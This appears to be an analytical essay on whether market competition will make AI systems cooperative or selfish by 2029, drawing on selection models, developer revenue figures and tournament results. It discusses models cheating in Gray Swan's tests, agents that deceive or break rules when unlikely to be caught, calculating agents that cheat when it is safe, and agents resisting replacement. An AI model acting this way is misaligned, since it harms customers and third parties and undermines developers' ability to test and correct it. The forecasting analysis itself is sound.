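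The starting model mattered at least as much as selection. In tournaments where each round had a 10 per cent chance of being the last, the older Gemini cooperated in 63 per cent of its moves and the newer one in 85 per cent. Reproduction could not have caused that difference, because it only made more copies of the same model. When the chance of ending was 75 per cent, the newer models from OpenAI and Google played nearly opposite strategies under identical instructions. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so another run could have ended differently. Vallinder and Hughes repeated their runs and got different outcomes.

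The bigger difficulty for someone forecasting markets is that the tournament defines success differently. A model reproduces in the tournament by scoring points against whoever it meets, whereas people in a market keep or drop a model according to how well it serves them. Customers may abandon an agent that exploits their suppliers if those suppliers then refuse to deal with them. They can also value an agent that gives up a gain to keep its word, which would only lose it points in the tournament.

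The tournaments also leave out developers. A company whose agents were losing as badly as OpenAI's did in the 75 per cent tournament would step in before the last one disappeared. It could retrain them to defect, or it could arrange longer contracts with its customers and the other companies, which would make cooperation advantageous again.

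## Two predictions assessed from start to finish

The cooperative prediction is that by the end of 2029 competition will have made leading AI systems value cooperation for its own sake, and the selfish prediction is that it will have made them selfish. Both are stronger than the arguments behind them, since Millidge attaches several conditions to his and Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, writes about the coming decades without setting a date. The deadline makes it possible to check both predictions against numbers.

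### How much faster a disposition would have to grow

Suppose "leading AI systems" means the models of five developers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 28 per cent of the five developers' combined computing power at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind 26, Anthropic 19, Meta 16 and SpaceX 10. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10 per cent as much as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so adding them would change the population only slightly.

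Developers pass dispositions on through their training recipes, and a disposition spreads when customers spend more on the models that have it. The table uses the log-odds rule to show the selection strength a disposition needs to reach half of all use in three years. The figures in brackets show how much faster than its rivals it must grow in each generation.

| Starting share | Nine four-month generations | 36 monthly generations |
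|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.51 (67%) | 0.13 (14%) |
| 5% | 0.33 (39%) | 0.08 (9%) |
| 10% | 0.24 (28%) | 0.06 (6%) |
| 28% | 0.10 (11%) | 0.03 (3%) |

A 5 per cent start suits a disposition that appears in only some of a developer's models, while one that appears in all of them would start at 10 to 28 per cent.

### How fast developers outgrow one another

Early in 2026, Epoch AI compared the annualised revenue (recent revenue projected over a year) of the two largest developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. Since passing $1 billion, Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year and OpenAI's 3.4-fold, which gives an s of 0.36 per four months. Anthropic's slower growth after July 2025 gives an s of 0.24. An s of 0.36 lasting three years would be just enough to raise a type's share from 5 per cent to more than half.

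The gap is unsteady in later figures. The figures up to July come from *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), which warns that the dates and amounts are uncertain. The October figures come from *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026) for Anthropic and *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) for OpenAI.

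| Period in 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | s per four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the year to end of July | $9bn to $65bn | $21bn to $40bn | 0.76 |
| End of July to end of October | $65bn to $81bn | $40bn to $50bn | about 0 |

Quarterly results show the same pattern. Anthropic's revenue was $4.73 billion in the first quarter, according to Fortune (2026), and more than doubled in the second. It then grew 45 per cent to $16.8 billion in the third, according to Wheatley (2026) in *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*. OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster between the second and third quarters, by 50 per cent according to Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*, described spending data from US companies that pointed the same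 way in August. OpenAI's annualised revenue was then flat for two months, and Forlini reports that the poor reception of GPT-6.2 was at least part of the reason.

The companies could not predict their own growth either. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic had projected at most fourfold growth for 2026. By the end of October, its annualised revenue had grown ninefold.

Anthropic and OpenAI also count revenue differently. If a customer pays $100 for AI through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100 and OpenAI records only its share, as Mills (2026) explains in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. Counted Anthropic's way, OpenAI's $50 billion would be about $70 billion. This difference considerably affects their relative size, but it distorts the gap in their growth only if the proportion of cloud sales changes.

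Gemini, Google's model, is the winner if we count users instead. EMARKETER's *Gemini gains ground on ChatGPT with 25% US DAU share* reports that over six months ChatGPT's share of daily US users fell from 57 to 42 per cent, while Gemini's rose from 13 to 25 per cent. Gemini's s relative to ChatGPT was therefore 0.64 per four months. Claude, Anthropic's model, reached only 4 per cent.

A developer's whole growth advantage is an upper limit on what its models' dispositions contributed, unless something else was slowing its growth. You and Bye suggest that revenue surged in 2026 because coding agents became good enough to be widely useful, which is a matter of ability rather than disposition. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least in Gray Swan's tests, yet OpenAI's revenue stopped growing after its release. Customers probably had other reasons, but the market still moved against the lineage that cheated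 least. Nobody has measured how much of a growth gap dispositions explain. If they explain a tenth of the 0.36, s is 0.036, and a disposition that starts at 5 per cent reaches only 7 per cent after nine generations.

### The cooperative prediction

Cooperative behaviour has a real chance of spreading by 2029. In the ten-round game, tit-for-tat grows once more than 5.6 per cent of agents play it, and any one of the five developers could supply that many. Suppose agents meet at random, each point of payoff adds 0.05 to growth per generation, and all agents except one developer's defect. If OpenAI's agents played tit-for-tat, cooperation would reach half the population in a little over three generations. Anthropic's would take about six generations and Meta's about eight, so all three would get there before the deadline. SpaceX's would take 17 generations, or nearly six years.

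The result changes if agents expect fewer rounds with a partner. With four rounds, the threshold would be one sixth, just above Meta's 16 per cent. With two, none of the five could start the spread alone.

But the prediction is about values, and selection can separate sincere cooperators from calculating ones only when an agent could cheat safely. If one deal in a hundred offers such a chance, worth a fifth of the deal's value, the calculating agents earn 0.2 per cent more. Even if each type grew in exact proportion to its earnings, nine generations would lower the sincere agents' share from 50 per cent by less than half a percentage point, leaving it almost exactly where training had set it.

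Training on human writing may have led a large share of the systems to value cooperation from the start, as Millidge suggests. If so, competition did not give them that value and at most left it in place. Fast redesign doesn't favor agents that value cooperation either, because developers reward the cooperation they can see, and agents that don't value cooperation also show it.

### The selfish prediction

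Whether this prediction comes true depends first on what "selfish" means. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates Hendrycks's argument, counts an AI system as selfish if it automates a task and leaves many people jobless, even when the system has no idea what a human is. On that definition, the prediction could come true because companies use more AI systems, without any change in how the systems behave.

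A narrower definition is that a system breaks rules or deceives people for gain when it is unlikely to be caught. It matters who gets hurt:

- If the system cheats its own customer, the customer has a reason to leave once they notice.
- If it cheats other people on the customer's behalf, the customer may be pleased, and only the law or the system's developer pushes back.
- If it resists being replaced, its developer has a reason to discard it, provided tests reveal the resistance.

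Hendrycks's example of an agent told not to get caught breaking the law belongs to the middle case, where his argument is strongest.

Three years may also be too short for cheating lineages to lose out in the market. Suppose cheating adds 0.05 to a lineage's logarithmic growth per generation, and each generation brings a 10 per cent chance of a scandal that halves its customers. Scandals reduce logarithmic growth by an average of 0.069 per generation, so cheating loses in the long run. But a cheating lineage has a 39 per cent chance of reaching the end of 2029 without a scandal, and it would then be 57 per cent larger than if it had been honest. With five lineages, one or two such survivors would make it look as if competition rewards cheating. A losing disposition could even spread to all five by chance. By the fixation formula, a type that starts in a single lineage and is 10 per cent less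 fit than the others has a 16 per cent chance of taking over.

Current models give the prediction little support. In Gray Swan's tests, the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX had an average cheating rate of 16 per cent. The average falls to 10 per cent when weighted by each developer's computing power, a rough proxy for how much its models are used, because the model that cheated most comes from the developer with the least computing power. This could be because cheating drives customers away, or because richer developers can afford to do more to prevent it.

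### Which inputs change the verdict

The next table applies to any disposition, cooperative or selfish. It assumes the same amount of luck as the earlier example of two lineages, a standard deviation of 1.5 in the logarithm of relative size over three years. The last column also requires competition to last, assuming a 20 per cent chance each year that it ends.

| Starting share and selection strength | Typical share after three years | Chance of a majority | Chance of a majority and continued competition |
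|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, s = 0.036 | 7% | 4% | 2% |
| 5%, s = 0.36 | 57% | 58% | 30% |
| 5%, s = 0.36, reversing after 18 months | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| 28%, s = 0.036 | 35% | 34% | 17% |
| 5%, monthly generations, s = 0.036 in each | 16% | 14% | 7% |
| 5%, monthly generations, s = 0.36 in each | over 99.9% | nearly 100% | 51% |

The assessment depends most on how much of the growth gap the disposition causes. If it causes all of the gap, and the gap lasts, a takeover is more likely than not while competition continues. This no longer holds if the gap reverses halfway through, and in the revenue figures a gap of 0.76 disappeared within one year. A large starting share also makes a takeover more likely, although a disposition that starts at 28 per cent would have a 26 per cent chance of reaching a majority by luck alone.

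Monthly generations change the verdict only if selection is as strong in one month as it was in four. In the bottom row, the favoured type would then outgrow its rivals 75-fold in a year. During its best seven months, Anthropic outgrew OpenAI at a rate of about tenfold a year. Customers are unlikely to switch fast enough to produce a 75-fold gain, and the business market is no longer growing fast enough for newcomers to make up the difference. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) found that companies' spending on AI rose only 1.65 per cent in October. Developers could select that strongly among their own candidate models, but then the prediction would have to be about their tests.

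The annual chance that competition ends matters less than these inputs. Lowering it from 20 to 5 per cent raises the figure in the top row from 2 to about 3 per cent, and the figure in the row for a 28 per cent start from 17 to 29 per cent.

### What survives of each prediction

Predictions from selection come in four grades. The weakest gives only the direction in which competition pushes. The second excludes behaviours that lose badly, the third lists the possible outcomes, and the strongest gives a single outcome. Both predictions in this section give a single outcome, but neither has enough support to be that specific.

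| Grade | Cooperative prediction | Selfish prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Towards keeping agreements with partners who will return | Towards gains for the customer at other people's expense, where nobody checks |
| Exclusion | Agents that openly cheat the customers they depend on | Agents so scrupulous that they refuse ordinary work |
| List of outcomes | Cooperation from sincere agents, calculating ones or both; or continued defection where partners rarely meet again | Cheating that differs by market, or cheating that developers hold down everywhere |
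| Single outcome | Not supported | Not supported |

A behaviour with an s of −1 falls from half the population to about one part in 8,000 in nine generations, even if it never disappears. To predict exclusion, a forecaster needs evidence that selection against the behaviour is that strong. Gray Swan's tracker still lists models that cheat in more than half of its runs, so customers had not excluded that kind of cheating by December 2026.

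The selfish prediction keeps slightly more of its original force, because it has to be right only about behaviour.

### Predictions that could turn out wrong

A testable version of either prediction needs a date, a measure and a condition under which it applies. It also needs a comparison that separates competition from whatever developers do on purpose. The cooperative prediction could become:

> If at least four of the five developers still compete on 31 December 2029, the leading models of at least three developers will keep their agreements in 90 per cent of staged deals where cheating is safe and profitable. This rate will have risen more since 2026 among agents that deal repeatedly with the same partners than among other agents.

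The staged deals have to look real, because a model that recognises the test may behave better than usual. The test compares two kinds of agent because developers could raise the rate everywhere by training for it. If the rate rises equally in both groups, repeated dealing is not the cause. Success would rule out the simplest calculating agent, which cheats whenever cheating is safe, but it would not prove that the models value cooperation.

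For the selfish prediction, the measure could be Gray Swan's:

> If customers still cannot inspect what their agents did, on 31 December 2029 the average cheating rate in the same 25 scenarios, weighted by use, will be higher than in December 2026. It will also exceed the unweighted average.

The unweighted average treats all developers alike, so the weighted average exceeds it only if the more popular models cheat more. The weighted average is currently lower, at about 10 per cent against 16, so the prediction requires a reversal. If both averages rise but the weighted average stays lower, developers have let cheating increase without customers moving towards the models that cheat most. The scenarios must also stay secret enough that developers cannot train on them.

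### Common mistakes

Most mistakes in this kind of forecast leave a mark in the wording:

- **Naming no generation length.** The text says "over many generations" and never gives a number of months. Hendrycks says, correctly, that the number of generations matters and not the time, but he then says that several could fit into minutes. His own example of web browsers has both weekly patches and larger changes year by year, which would make 156 generations in three years or only three.
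- **Treating a stable outcome as a reached one.** A sentence of the form "cooperation is stable, so AI systems will cooperate" has no starting share in it and no rate.
- **Inferring values from behaviour.** The verb changes partway through, from "cooperates" to "cares" or from "takes" to "wants", with no new evidence in between.
- **Reading fitness from a winner.** A writer notes that the fastest-growing developer's models have some trait and concludes that customers want it. The missing comparison is with a rival of similar ability and price that lacks the trait.
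- **Changing the population.** An argument starts with AI agents that copy themselves and ends with chatbots that companies sell, or begins with firms and ends with the firms' models.
- **Defining the trait so widely that the forecast can't fail.** If every system that displaces workers is selfish, no observation in 2029 could count against the prediction.
- **Extending the latest trend.** A forecast made in July 2026 from that year's revenue would have had Anthropic outgrowing OpenAI about tenfold a year, and one made in October would have had them growing equally.
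- **Assuming that competition continues.** The text discusses the long run without giving any chance that a merger, a ban or a dominant system comes first.

Selection can change AI systems substantially long before they reach equilibrium, so it is the opposite mistake to conclude that competition will have little effect because convergence would take a century. With an s of only 0.09, about the size of Anthropic's current lead over OpenAI in the growth of computing spending, a disposition goes from 10 to 20 per cent of use in nine generations. In a market the size of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users, those ten points are 90 million people.
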